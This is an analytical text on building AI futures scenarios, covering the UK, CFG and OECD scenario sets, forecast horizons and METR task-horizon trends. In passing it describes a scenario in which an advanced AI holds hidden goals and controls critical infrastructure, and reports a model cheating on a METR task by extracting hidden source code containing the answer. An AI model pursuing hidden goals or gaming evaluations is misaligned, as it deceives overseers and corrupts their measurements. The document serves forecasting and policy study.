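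Adding drivers solves this problem but multiplies the combinations. With *k* two-ended drivers there are 2^*k* combinations, so five drivers give 32 and nine give 512. Writing 32 useful stories is impractical, and few officials would read that many. Morphological analysis systematically reduces the number. Analysts list the possible outcomes for each driver, combine them, and discard the combinations that contradict themselves.

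### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) used this method with advice from more than 70 experts. The office worked quickly in 2023 so that the scenarios could inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and it concedes that it may have missed some evidence.

It first used desk research and workshops to identify 27 uncertain factors, which it grouped into five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and access, safety, the level of use, and geopolitics. In every scenario, it also assumed some trends that it considered more certain, for example that the leading models would keep improving over the next few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front.

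The office then gave each critical uncertainty two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, these range from AI that improves gradually and responds to requests under human oversight to an early form of AGI that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. The office calls these axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to reach a manageable number of combinations, and it added the detail back later.

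Some of the axes also combine factors that could vary independently. The "open access" end has many small developers and open-source models, along with lower investment and lower computing requirements for each model, so an expensive model that its developer gives away fits neither end. The "higher use" end includes a public that feels positive about AI, so the axis has no place for heavy use despite public hostility. The office still described something close to that in a scenario where companies automate widely and face a strong backlash.

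Five axes with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The office tested all 40 pairs of outcomes from different axes and eliminated the combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. The method chapter does not list the 19 eliminated combinations or give the reasons for each.

A few judgments can remove that many. Ruling out one pair of settings on two axes eliminates 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can still be combined in eight ways. Suppose the five axes are arranged in a row, and the analysts decide only that the high ends of neighboring axes can never occur together. Those four decisions leave exactly 13 combinations. The office may have ruled out more pairs than this, with more overlap among the combinations they eliminate, but a reader who disagreed with one or two of those judgments could end up with a noticeably different list.

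Experts then voted on the 13, and the office chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce," technology companies control capable but narrow systems, and automation starts to replace workers. In "AI Wild West," many actors, including authoritarian states, have moderately capable systems. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" begins with the release of highly capable open-source models, which cause harm through misuse and accidents. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge," one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In "AI Disappoints," progress is slower than investors hoped.

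The vote selected for variety, so the five scenarios are not the most likely of the 13. The office also left out largely favorable futures because it wanted to put policies under strain. An official therefore can't judge how likely an outcome is by counting how many of the five include it.

### A consistency matrix with three drivers

An invented example shows how the checking works and how it can go wrong. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow. The best models are either closed, kept on a few companies' own servers, or open for anyone to download. Safeguards against misuse either hold or fail. The analysts check the 12 possible pairs of outcomes and rule out two.

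| | Closed access | Open access | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Possible | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Slow progress | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Closed access | | | Possible | Possible |
| Open access | | | Ruled out | Possible |

They reject fast progress with open access because they think only a few rich companies could pay for the training, and these companies would not give the results away. They reject open access with working safeguards because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Five of the eight full combinations remain.

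| Progress | Access | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Closed | Hold | Kept |
| Fast | Closed | Fail | Kept |
| Fast | Open | Hold | Struck out |
| Fast | Open | Fail | Struck out |
| Slow | Closed | Hold | Kept |
| Slow | Closed | Fail | Kept |
| Slow | Open | Hold | Struck out |
| Slow | Open | Fail | Kept |

The claim about downloaded models has good technical support, but the claim about fast progress and open access is a guess about how companies will behave, and recent evidence counts against it. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), its second set of scenarios, developers currently release an open-weight model of equal ability about three months after a closed one. If a leading company publishes its best model, or someone steals and publishes it, fast progress, open access and failed safeguards would occur together. The analysts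 would have no scenario for this combination, although it may be the one officials most need to think about. The British experts avoided this mistake in 2023 by including "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which describes roughly that future.

If each driver has two possible outcomes, ruling out one pair of outcomes from different drivers removes a quarter of all combinations. That is 2 of 8 combinations with three drivers and 128 of 512 with nine, so mistakenly ruling out a pair removes more combinations when there are more drivers. Checking pairs can also miss contradictions, because three outcomes may be compatible two at a time but not all together.

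As a precaution, analysts can record why they removed each combination, so that someone can restore it if the reason stops being true. This is more practical than removing only logical contradictions, which would leave nearly as many combinations as before because most doubtful combinations in AI are unlikely rather than contradictory.

### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science replaced its scenarios in June 2026, after large changes in AI capability, investment and geopolitics. It kept broadly the same critical uncertainties but brought the total to six by separating labor displacement from adoption, because reviewers thought the first set had confused how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. It also moved constraints such as computing power and data into the capability category.

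The scores now run from 1 to 5 and are relative to what is plausible by 2030. A 1 on capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and a 5 on security still allows for some malicious use. On the labor axis, a high score means that AI replaces many workers. The narratives give the five new scenarios these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Global cooperation |
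|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios are scored on six five-point scales, which allow 15,625 possible combinations. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, for example. The office says its methodology is unchanged but gives no new count of the combinations it considered or rejected. Instead, an annex matches each new scenario with the most similar old one and lists the adjustments, so the office seems to have revised the old set rather than repeated the whole selection.

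The three capability scores correspond to three trajectories. In the slowest, AI systems write nearly all code and, in fields such as software, finish tasks that would take an experienced person days. They remain weak at open-ended work and original ideas, and they speed up AI research without fully automating it. In the middle trajectory, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an expert a month or longer. It automates a large part of AI research, but returns diminish because computing power and good data are scarce. In the fastest, automated research sets off rapid self-improvement, and AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task.

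The slow and middle trajectories have two scenarios each. AI can do most remote work in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, companies keep people involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, unemployment in Britain reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad.

These two scenarios don't meet the strict definition of a pair because their other five scores also differ. A reader can't tell whether the job losses come from faster adoption, concentrated ownership or weaker international cooperation. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same problem, and their identical capability scores have different causes. Progress slows in Slow Burn because of limits in computing power, data and current model designs, while in Open Frontier it slows because a geopolitical conflict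 disrupts the supply of chips. That conflict would also affect trade and cooperation even if AI progress didn't slow.

### Why Take-Off has no second scenario

The fastest trajectory has only one scenario, Take-Off. The United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety to keep up. The most advanced system has hidden goals it picked up in training, and it already controls critical infrastructure.

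The Government Office for Science explains this only indirectly, in its annex on changes. The first set had two scenarios with highly advanced AI. "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" scored 4 on safety, and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scored 1. The office merged them because they overlapped, and it gave the merged scenario a 1. It filled the vacant place with Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities. It also lowered the capability score of "Wild West" from 3 to 1 and renamed it Open Frontier. The arrangement of two, two and one seems to result from these separate edits. The office never argues that a take-off can happen in only one way.

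Its annex on how the uncertainties affect each other offers some support for the bleak scores. Higher capability tends to reduce access, because leading companies need huge resources and keep control of the results. It also tends to reduce security, because safety work lags behind, and to reduce cooperation, because countries start to race. But the office qualifies these claims, noting, for example, that highly capable systems could also push countries to cooperate.

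The merger therefore removed a rapid take-off with fairly good safety, which the 2023 scores had allowed. It also removed a take-off in which open models stay close to the frontier. In Take-Off, notable developers have stopped publishing their weights, and open models are highly capable but lag further behind. Both combinations had passed the original consistency check and the vote, and the annex contains no new evidence against either.

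### Nine parameters at the Centre for Future Generations

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) as the product of expert consultation and morphological analysis. The exercise was larger than the British one. CFG began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then reduced them to nine by looking for those that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped some as "upstream" because they matter mainly through their effect on other parameters. A global economic crisis, for example, would make it harder for AI companies to raise money. It dropped others as "downstream" because they mostly follow from the rest.

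The nine are useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, alignment methods that keep working on very capable systems, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models, escalating rivalry between the two countries, and an international safety agreement. Each is either true or false, and CFG defines most of them precisely enough to check. Automated research means that AI speeds up the entire research process at least threefold, and a safety agreement must include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China. These definitions are easier to apply than the British scales, which use phrases such as "relatively stable."

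Nine true-or-false parameters give 512 combinations. CFG discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, working with pairs and triplets of parameters. It describes four such exclusions:

- It left out worlds with neither automated research nor reliable alignment, because alignment matters less when AI systems are less capable.
- It left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. CFG considers this plausible but thought misuse more relevant to policymakers. (The code it prints for this exclusion describes the opposite combination.)
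- It assumed that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race without automated research, because governments would not see enough at stake.
- It ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead, unless there is an international agreement.

Leaving out harmless open models could mislead a reader who sees only the finished scenarios. The release of a powerful open model goes badly in "Decentralised mayhem," and no companion scenario shows one going well. The reader might conclude that CFG found a harmless release implausible, when it had only judged one less useful to write about.

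The assumption about an arms race is open to dispute. In the British Open Frontier scenario, progress is slow and AI does not fully automate research, but the world has still split into American and Chinese spheres, and state cyberattacks are driving escalation. This is not exactly what CFG excluded, because its definition of rivalry requires both governments to launch very large AI projects. But it suggests that another group of experts found serious rivalry plausible without an extraordinary jump in capability.

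CFG's exclusion of scenarios that combine a front-runner with a narrow American lead implicitly assumes that the front-runner is American. CFG defines a front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, and it calls the American lead narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner is incompatible with a narrow lead, but a Chinese front-runner fits both definitions because the best American developer is then behind. The rule therefore removes the case in which China pulls clearly ahead without a treaty, even though that case is consistent.

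If CFG made only these four exclusions, 210 of the 512 combinations would remain. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical stories, according to whether the differences between them would change a decision. One story had automated research, a marginal American lead and no treaty, and CFG asked whether reliable alignment or open models would change it enough to justify a separate scenario. Most of the reduction probably happened at this stage, where the judgments are hardest for an outsider to check.

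Comments from 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry, changed the stories further. CFG started with 25 parameters and ended up with two main drivers, pace and concentration, which is fairly close to a two-by-two grid. The longer process still had some value, because the writers had to decide what happens to open models, alignment and diplomacy in each story.

### The OECD's four trajectories

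The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) avoided most of these choices by varying capability alone. At a March 2025 meeting, its expert group planned to study how AI might evolve before turning to the effects on particular sectors (OECD, 2025). The result, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), combines a literature review, expert interviews, foresight methods and trend extrapolation, but gives no probabilities.

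The four trajectories describe what AI can do in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need detailed instructions and review. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If rapid progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month, though it still learns poorly from experience. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own broad goals as circumstances change.

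The range is so wide because experts disagree about why AI has improved. Every year since 2010, developers have more than quadrupled the computing power used to train the leading models, and performance has risen fairly predictably as a result. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is a pattern in past data and could end. Some experts think current systems rely mostly on sophisticated memorization, in which case progress may reach a limit. Others see evidence of real reasoning. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't exclude any of the four trajectories.

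They also break capability into nine parts, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, and score each from 1 to 5. Separate scores allow for uneven progress, as in two of their eight variants, "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI," which a single capability score would not show.

The British trajectories closely match the OECD's last three but do not include a stall. In 2023 the office treated continued improvement as one of its more certain trends, so it excluded a stall before checking any combinations. Events have partly supported this choice. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and METR's estimate of the longest task horizon rose from nearly five hours in December 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, so a halt at the 2025 level is no longer possible. Progress could still stop at a higher level before 2030, and a government that spends heavily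 on AI would want to know how its plans would fare if that happened.

Agreement between these organizations is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share people and some text. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's scenarios and advised on the British office's 2026 scenarios. In their fastest trajectories, both the OECD and the British office expect robots to handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles."

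### Whether the drivers are independent

Crossing drivers freely makes most sense if knowing the value of one is little help in predicting another. The Government Office for Science defines its axes as independent in its glossary, but much of an annex covers how they influence each other. CFG made causal independence its main test, but two of its four exclusions are based on the idea that something can't happen, or doesn't matter, without automated research, and any exclusion of this kind means that the drivers depend on each other.

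Automated research creates the strongest links between drivers because it changes capability, concentration and safety together. If AI systems do most of a company's research, the company can improve its models faster than rivals that still depend on people, so its lead grows and control becomes more concentrated. New models also arrive more often, which leaves less time to test each one.

Treating such drivers as independent can badly distort judgments about which combinations deserve attention. Suppose an analyst gives automated research a 30% chance, dominance by one developer a 50% chance and failure of safety methods a 40% chance. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If instead automated research raises the chance of dominance to 80%, and the two together raise the chance of safety failure to 70%, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7, or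 about 17%, nearly three times as high. A consistency matrix can't show this difference, because it records only whether a combination is possible.

Automated research may also have the opposite effects. It could discover cheaper training methods that smaller companies copy, which would spread control more widely. AI systems could also work on safety as well as capability. In Augmented Growth they do a large part of AI research, and security still gets the highest score. It therefore seems better to settle the question of automated research first, then consider the other drivers separately for each answer. The writers should also keep at least one scenario that goes against the expected pattern, such as rapid automation with many competing developers, if they can explain how it would happen.

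Job loss is harder to classify. CFG treated it as downstream, because it depends largely on how autonomously AI can work, while the British office made it a driver in 2026. CFG's choice makes it easier to explain causes, since a writer who sets the level of job loss in advance can't also present it as a finding. But the British choice is reasonable too, because employers might use equally capable AI either to expand output or to replace staff, and nobody knows which they will prefer.

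The office concedes that it mostly assumed more capable AI leads to wider adoption. But laws, costs or public distrust could keep people from using very capable systems, and job losses might then be small. None of the five scenarios covers this case. It is quite different from Slow Burn, where adoption is low partly because the technology is limited. Here, a change in the law could quickly bring very capable systems into use.

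The right drivers also depend on who is asking. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI, so it took the technology as a given and concentrated on access, security, adoption and international cooperation. It used three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Capability is 3 in two of these and 5 in the other, so capability still varied somewhat in the comparison.

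## Setting the time horizon

Once writers have chosen their drivers, they have to decide when the scenarios will end. RIVM tells its analysts that there is no clear-cut way to choose. If the horizon is too close, the uncertainties have no time to affect the outcome. If it is too distant, the scenarios become speculative, though that can be acceptable when the aim is to set out a vision. RIVM suggests 25 years for public health, where population aging is central, and thinks climate scenarios can run for more than 50 years. For technology, even a ten-year horizon may be difficult.

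AI scenario writers generally choose an end date for one or more of four reasons: they expect a capability milestone around then, it gives governments enough time to act, they no longer trust a trend beyond it, or it follows a convention such as a round year or an election. These reasons often conflict. If a writer expects AI to automate research in 2028 but thinks a new law would take until 2030, the scenario must either end before the law passes or describe two years of a world that automated research has already changed.

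### Five dates and the reasons for them

*AI 2027* is named for the year its writers considered the single most likely for AGI when the scenario came out, although their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can have a low probability and come before the median. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the total chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The scenario's horizon is also later than the year in the title, since both endings continue to 2030.

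Anthropic set its two scenarios in 2028 because it expects transformative AI to have arrived by then. It also thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, and two years is long enough for decisions made in 2026 to affect which country has the better models. The date also falls within the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, so Anthropic didn't have to guess who would win the next election. But a scenario that ends when transformative AI arrives leaves out most of what those systems would do afterward.

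The British government, the OECD and the World Economic Forum all chose 2030 as their horizon. A round year about four years away suits the corporate planners the Forum wrote for. The Government Office for Science kept 2030 when it replaced its 2023 scenarios in 2026. This shortened its horizon from seven years to four, which partly explains why the least capable AI in the new set is so much better than today's.

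The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed experts on how AI will affect the balance of power by 2035. Brandt and Segal do not explain the choice of year in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, but they suggest that respondents had little confidence in their answers because predicting a decade ahead is hard. Still, a 2028 horizon would probably have been too short, because the survey asked about international rules and the distribution of power, which usually change more slowly than software.

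AI Futures Project named *AI 2040* after its end date, the year to which the scenario's recommended deal delays superintelligence. The group thinks AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, but it also explains that a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. Unum's planners chose the same year only to look past their current strategy, so two scenarios with the same end date can be poor candidates for comparison.

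### When month-long and year-long tasks might arrive

A writer who wants to base the end date on a trend can use METR's task horizon. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes a human expert, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The 50% task horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a task horizon of 12 hours.

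If the task horizon doubles every *D* days, it takes *D* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀) days to grow from *H*₀ to *H*. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, AI systems need 3.8 doublings to reach month-long tasks and 7.4 to reach year-long ones.

The dates depend heavily on the doubling time, *D*. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The table below uses a fast doubling time of 89 days, a middle one of four months, and a slow one of 207 days, which is a little longer than METR's estimate for the whole period.

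| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

A scenario that ends in December 2028 includes month-long tasks at all three rates, but year-long tasks only at the two faster ones. Writers who put year-long tasks in a 2028 scenario therefore assume that the rapid growth since 2024 will continue. They could also make this assumption the driver, with year-long tasks arriving in only one scenario.

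AI systems reach year-long tasks by December 2030 at every rate in the table. To leave these tasks out, a writer has to assume a doubling time of more than about 243 days, which is longer than any of METR's estimates. The main questions for a 2030 scenario are therefore whether the trend continues at all, whether test results carry over to real work, and what people do with the systems.

Writers should specify the month as well as the year. If the task horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during 2028, so two scenarios set in that year could describe very different technology.

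### How far to trust the trend

In May 2026, when METR added its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time. The table extends the line to month-long and year-long tasks, well beyond the range METR could reliably measure.

Even the 12-hour starting point is uncertain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few that it couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed human experts on five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. With a four-month doubling time, a true starting value of 66 hours would put month-long tasks in July 2026, and 5 hours would put them in October 2027.

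The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Over the 7.4 doublings needed to reach year-long tasks, that difference makes the projected date more than eight months earlier.

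METR also had trouble measuring newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a task horizon of about one work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand, but they fit the middle row of the table. If a work week is 40 hours, the growth from Claude Opus 4.6 in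 February to Astra in September corresponds to one doubling every four months. Extrapolating from Astra with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives April 2027 for month-long tasks and May 2028 for year-long ones.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a computer can usually score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace many workers, because the tasks involve no other agents and few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of human experts too small and biased. METR has acknowledged the first complaint, and the November update included tasks that require more judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows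 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's internal data shows the same gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. A 50% success rate therefore corresponds to tasks of a few hours in OpenAI's own research, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

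Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. Naam estimates that AI systems can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data give task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the middle rate. If the same gap applied at a 50% success rate, AI systems would be able to handle year-long research tasks in March 2030 instead of July 2028, and at the slow rate not until 2033. Naam also thinks the gap is growing, which would push the dates back further.

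If the milestone is a test result, all three rates of progress reach it by 2030. If it is real research, the outcome in 2030 still depends on the rate, as it does for test results in 2028. Writers therefore need to say which kind of milestone they mean before they choose the date.

### Leaving enough time for policy

The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* cites it as an example of lawmaking that takes years while the technology changes in months, and adds that the act will be hard to amend. At the rates in the table, the task horizon would grow about 39-fold in three years with the slow doubling time and 512-fold with a four-month one. If lawmakers started work when AI systems could do 12-hour tasks, the systems would be able to do tasks of nearly three months by the time they finished with the slow doubling time, or tasks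 of three years with the four-month one.

If the EU proposed a similar law in January 2027, it would probably not pass before 2030, and companies would then need time to comply. Two scenarios that end in 2028, one with the proposal and one without, would therefore look almost the same, and a reader might conclude that the law was useless when it had not yet taken effect. An analyst could avoid this by choosing a later end date or by starting both scenarios after the law has passed.

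A 2028 horizon works better for measures governments can adopt quickly. The US government can change many of its export controls on chips without a new act of Congress, so Anthropic's 2028 scenarios leave time for at least some of the policies they compare. Companies can change their own testing rules even faster.

RIVM notes that many people, including policymakers, rarely look more than one or two years ahead. It suggests reassuring them that analysts will eventually translate findings about the distant future into actions for the coming years. An official reading a 2035 scenario may therefore need a list of decisions for 2027.

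Elections can matter as much as the legislative process. A scenario that ends in 2030 includes nearly two years of the next US president's term, so its writers must assume something about that president's policies. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, the new president's first year. A version that stopped at the end of 2028 could have included the election campaign but not the agreement.

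### Calendar dates and event dates

A scenario can end on a calendar date, such as December 2030, or at a set time after an event, such as two years after AI automates coding. An event-based horizon doesn't become obsolete when forecasts change, because someone who expects automated coding in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2035 can use the same account of what happens next. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that planners reassess when certain observable events occur, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

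However, someone has to decide when the event has happened. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said that it had not reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to the company's use of its own AI, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.)

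*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. A scenario that ends two years after the threshold is crossed might therefore end in late 2028, or the two years might not have started.

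The milestone "AI automates coding" would be just as hard to date. OpenAI puts its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some kinds of programming could be almost fully automated years before others, so the writers would have to specify which kinds count.

A time horizon tied to an event also gives officials no date to put in a budget, and the event may never occur. If it does, the surrounding conditions will depend on when it happens. For example, two years after automated coding could be 2029 or 2037, with different governments in office and a different chip industry.

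An event horizon can also leave paired scenarios without the shared end date they require. An analyst who compared the two worlds in *AI 2040* one year after superintelligence would be comparing 2041 in the world with the deal to 2031 in the world without it. The world with the deal would have had ten more years of economic growth, which alone would account for some of its advantages.

A calendar horizon avoids this problem, but it can leave very different amounts of time after the milestone. A scenario that ends in December 2030 can cover at least three years of consequences if AI automates coding in 2027, but little more than one if that happens in late 2029. It is probably best to give both scenarios the same fixed end date, state when the milestone arrives in each, and decide in advance what would prompt a revision. For example, the writers could agree to revise both scenarios if AI systems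 still can't complete month-long software projects by the end of 2028.

### The dispute over the *AI 2027* timelines model

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a model that extrapolated METR's task horizon. One version assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal argued that this assumption had little evidence behind it and made the starting point almost irrelevant.

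The mathematics supports the complaint about the starting point. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take *D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*D* months. With a first doubling of four months, the task horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it starts. Growing from 12 hours to 2,000 hours takes about 22 months. Starting from 43 seconds, a thousandth of 12 hours, would increase that to only 34 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, growth to 2,000 hours would take 30 months from 12 hours and 69 months from 43 seconds.

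The writers had argued that growth should speed up because long tasks share many skills, so a system that can complete a one-year project may need to learn very little to complete a two-year one. Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but the group still thought growth could accelerate.

The evidence on acceleration is mixed. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fit much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But METR's later estimates show shorter doubling times for more recent periods. This could be the start of continuous acceleration or a single change in speed around 2024, and the two lead to very different forecast dates.

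Readers also tested the forecast against new models. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, a time horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate. A commenter pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of the year and doubted that any model would reach it. None did, but Naam's version of METR's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview reaching four hours in early 2026. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the forecast seems to have been wrong by months rather than years.

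By late 2026, *AI 2027* looked more accurate on some measures than on others. According to Naam, it originally forecast that AI systems would complete tasks lasting several months by November 2026, but METR's newest figure was about a week. He concedes that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between METR's tasks and real work. Zvi reads METR's findings on research speed at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario, in which AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027. If algorithms account for half of all progress and the other half continues at its old speed, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace, which is what METR estimated for October 2026. But METR's range goes as low as 1.3 times, which would mean that progress was well behind the scenario.

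### How forecasters and governments have revised their dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later and then earlier. In December 2025 it released a new model that forecast full automation of coding about three years later than its April 2025 model had. A METR researcher then published a simplified version, which METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes as a model of the time until near-full automation of AI research. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because task horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed.

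*AI 2040*, which followed in July, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody slows it down. This is later than in *AI 2027* but consistent with the April revision, because superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than automated coding. In an August interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo still thought the trends pointed to superintelligence within a few years.

The group doesn't know when AGI will arrive, and these revisions reflect that. But a forecaster who never revised a date during such rapid change would be less credible. The revisions also mean that a scenario whose plot depends on one exact year will soon look dated.

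Scenarios can also go out of date long before they end. The British government's first set for 2030 lasted less than three years. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of the evidence backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. That October, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained why it already needed an update. In that time, leading systems' scores on a very difficult expert-written test had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, so a scenario that runs to 2030 probably needs checking several times a year.

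### Whether human-level AI is always 20 years away

Skeptics sometimes dismiss all such dates because AI researchers have been promising human-level machines for decades. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions and found that more than a third of them put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers. A date in that range is convenient for the forecaster because it is close enough to interest people but too distant to be checked soon.

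Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters' expected dates for advanced AI have moved closer. If forecasters were still predicting a constant wait, those dates would move back by one year every year. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, so the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates for some AGI milestones fell from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

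The survey's median of 24 years is within Armstrong and Sotala's range, but earlier medians were above it, and many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than the range suggests. Sarma and colleagues mention credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, who expect AGI within one to four years. The old pattern therefore no longer describes the field well. The new dates may still be wrong, since forecasters can all move in the same direction because they are reacting to the same test scores.

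Forecasts could keep putting human-level AI three years away as time passes. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI overtaking humans about two years later, while *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, had this happening about four years later if there was no deal. But Kokotajlo's median wait for automated coding fell from about four years in December 2025 to a little over two years in April 2026. Forecasters need to keep a milestone's definition fixed and record the expected wait at each revision to tell whether the milestone is getting closer. If a forecast made in 2026 puts a milestone in 2030, the wait should be about two years by 2028.

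## Attaching probabilities and checking scenarios against events

Forecasters can check more of a scenario than its end date. A long scenario contains dozens of claims about test scores, company revenues and government decisions, and the chance that all of them come true is much lower than most readers would guess.

### Why a detailed story is less likely than it sounds

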